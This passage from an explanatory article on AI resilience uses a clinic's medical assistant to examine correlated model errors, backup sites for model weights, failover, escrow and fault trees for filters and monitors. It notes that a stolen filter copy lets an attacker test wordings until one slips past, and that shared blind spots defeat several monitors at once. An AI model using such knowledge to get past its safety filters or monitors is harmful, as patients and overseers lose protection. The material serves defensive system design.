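If the clinic's assistant wrongly treats a dose as safe, a monitor with the same base model is therefore more likely to make the same mistake. The effect may be smaller for a monitor trained only to recognise dangerous topics, because flagging any mention of a dose requires no knowledge of the right one. The clinic can also look for a guard model with a different base. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four public guard models, two based on Meta's Llama family, one on Mistral's models and one on Google's Gemma.

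### The warning from Zurich and St. Gallen

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The university warns in *AI Resilience* (2026) that failures could spread across entire industries because seemingly independent AI systems share weaknesses. The report distinguishes concentration, in which many companies depend on one supplier, from correlation, in which systems from different suppliers fail alike because they use similar data, designs or reasoning.

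A correlated failure may not cause an outage. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the pattern may emerge only through insurance claims, complaints, regulators' actions and lawsuits at unrelated organisations. If a filter fails this way, the first sign could be injured patients.

Zurich's report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with its own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report identifies possible weaknesses but does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Insurers also have a particular reason to worry, because they lose money when many customers claim at once. But the measured correlations between models' errors support the report's main point. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* summarises the report as a warning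 that using several suppliers gives a false sense of security. That warning is fair for shared mistakes but too strong for outages, where a second supplier on separate infrastructure can help a great deal.

### Every copy is another place to steal from

Backup copies can make a secret harder to keep. Suppose a developer stores secret weights at n sites, each with a 2% chance of compromise per year and each unavailable 1% of the time. If the sites are independent, the chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, while the share of time when all are down is 0.01ⁿ.

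| Sites | Chance of theft in a year | Time with no site available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 88 hours a year |
| 2 | 4.0% | 53 minutes a year |
| 3 | 5.9% | 32 seconds a year |
| 5 | 9.6% | Practically none |

In a fault tree, loss of service requires every site to fail (an AND gate), but theft requires a breach at only one (an OR gate), so each added site is another single point of failure for secrecy. Adding a second site prevents almost all the downtime. Each later site prevents very little more and adds nearly two percentage points of theft risk. If every site shares an administrator's password, one theft exposes them all and one mistake can shut them all down, so the extra sites are worth much less.

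A developer can protect backups of model weights by encrypting them and dividing the key among five holders, so that any three can restore it. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, a thief who already has the encrypted file has about a 0.008% chance of getting enough of the key to decrypt it. This doesn't protect weights in use, because the machine running a model has to decrypt them.

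If the clinic's base model is public, copying it reveals no secrets. Copying its filter is riskier, because anyone who steals a copy can try thousands of wordings in private until one passes. A second filter vendor also receives patients' messages, which gives an attacker another place to steal them from.

### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
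| Failing closed | Unchecked answers during an outage | Checks that run but give wrong results |
| Simple local filter | Outages and blind spots of the AI filter | Dangerous messages in unexpected words |
| Fixed version with a hash check | Silent updates and swapped files | Defects already in that version |
| Tested failover | Outages longer than the switch takes | Faults that the backup shares |
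| Escrow | A vendor's bankruptcy or withdrawal | Outages of a few hours |
| Safety tests on the backup | A backup that refuses less often | Weaknesses that the tests don't cover |

A simple local filter might be a list of words and patterns, such as the name of any painkiller near "dose", "double" or a number. It would run on the application's own server and use no model or outside host. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, by an executive of a company that sells risk-management software, likewise recommends keeping rule-based or manual alternatives. The list should run beside the AI filter every day, because using it only during outages would still mean failing open.

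A vendor that accepts only the version it tested will also reject an update that fixes a dangerous flaw, so it needs a quick way to test and approve new versions.

Failover means switching to a backup when a component fails. In Cloud Security Alliance's *how ai is reshaping enterprise resiliency*, a writer who used to review break-ins for a bank recalls a "wonderful resiliency policy" that failed in a crisis, and advises testing early and often. Even after ten successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a procedure that fails that often would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The backup may also be overloaded if many customers switch to it at once. Some users suspected this had happened to ChatGPT on 3 September 2026.

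Drills should cover more than switching suppliers. In *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Alexander Levi passes on the Zurich report's advice to check whether a company can reverse an AI system's decision, replace the service, or turn it off without stopping important work.

With escrow, a third party holds the filter's weights, code and thresholds, and releases them to customers if the vendor closes or withdraws the product. Customers then need time to set the filter up, and someone who knows how to run it. The escrowed copy must also match the version in use. If the filter calls another company's API, escrow cannot keep that API available. Escrow also adds another place from which someone could steal the weights.

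### Switching models in an emergency

When an assistant's usual model goes down, switching to another company's model can restore the service but lose safeguards. Any refusals the clinic's software firm added by fine-tuning the original model do not carry over. The new model still receives the instruction not to name doses, but may follow it less reliably. Messages no longer pass through the first provider's API filters. The monitor still runs, but nobody has checked whether it detects bad answers in the new model's style.

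Suppose the usual model answers 2% of dangerous questions and the backup answers 20%. If the backup handles 1% of the year's traffic, the yearly average rises only to 2.18%, which hardly shows in a report. During the outage, though, patients are ten times as likely to get a dangerous answer. An attacker who could overload the usual model could also force the switch.

The firm should therefore run the same safety tests on the backup before an emergency, with the prompts and filters it would use in one, and repeat them after every update to either model. The gateway should not be able to select the backup until it passes. If the main model failed before then, patients would see the clinic's telephone number instead of an untested assistant's answer.

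### The clinic's new cut sets

In the clinic's fault tree, B is a defect in the shared base model, H is a fault in the shared host, and a, f and m are separate mistakes by the assistant, filter and monitor. The clinic can first make the application fail closed, so that a host fault counts only if it is a takeover, and move the monitor to a second host, J. It can then replace the filter with one built on base C and the monitor with one built on base D. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

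| Design | Combinations that cause "dangerous answer, no alert" | Fewest faults needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | B + a·H + a·f·m | 1 |
| Failing closed, monitor on host J | B + a·(f + H)·(m + J) | 1 |
| Filter from base C, monitor from base D | (a + B)·(f + H + C)·(m + J + D) | 3 |
| The same design, counting a shared blind spot S | S + (a + B)·(f + H + C)·(m + J + D) | 1 |
| Word list added, which misses a message with w | w·S + w·(a + B)·(f + H + C)·(m + J + D) | 2 |

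The third row has 18 minimal cut sets, each with three members, and no single point of failure. That holds only if the three base models have nothing in common. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that they do have something in common, and a type of question that all three misjudge (S) is again enough by itself to cause a failure.

Suppose again that the assistant, filter and monitor each fail on 10% of dangerous questions, a fifth of the time for a shared reason. A fourth model with the same weaknesses would lower the joint failure rate from 2.05% to 2.00%. A crude word list that misses 40% of dangerous questions would lower it to 0.82% (0.4 × 2.05%), provided its misses are unrelated to the models', though a question in unusual slang could get past both. The list would also send nurses more harmless messages, perhaps 50 a day if it flags a tenth of 500. Tired nurses will overlook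 some of the dangerous ones, so the clinic should treat their review as another component that can fail.

All these designs assume that the application consults the word list and the filter and sends a copy of every answer to the monitor. If a faulty update makes it skip all three, one bad answer is enough to cause the top event, however many suppliers the clinic has. The clinic can catch such a fault by sending a known dangerous question every hour through the screen patients use and checking that it reaches a nurse. It should also send a marked test answer to the monitor, because a question that the filter stops never reaches the monitor.
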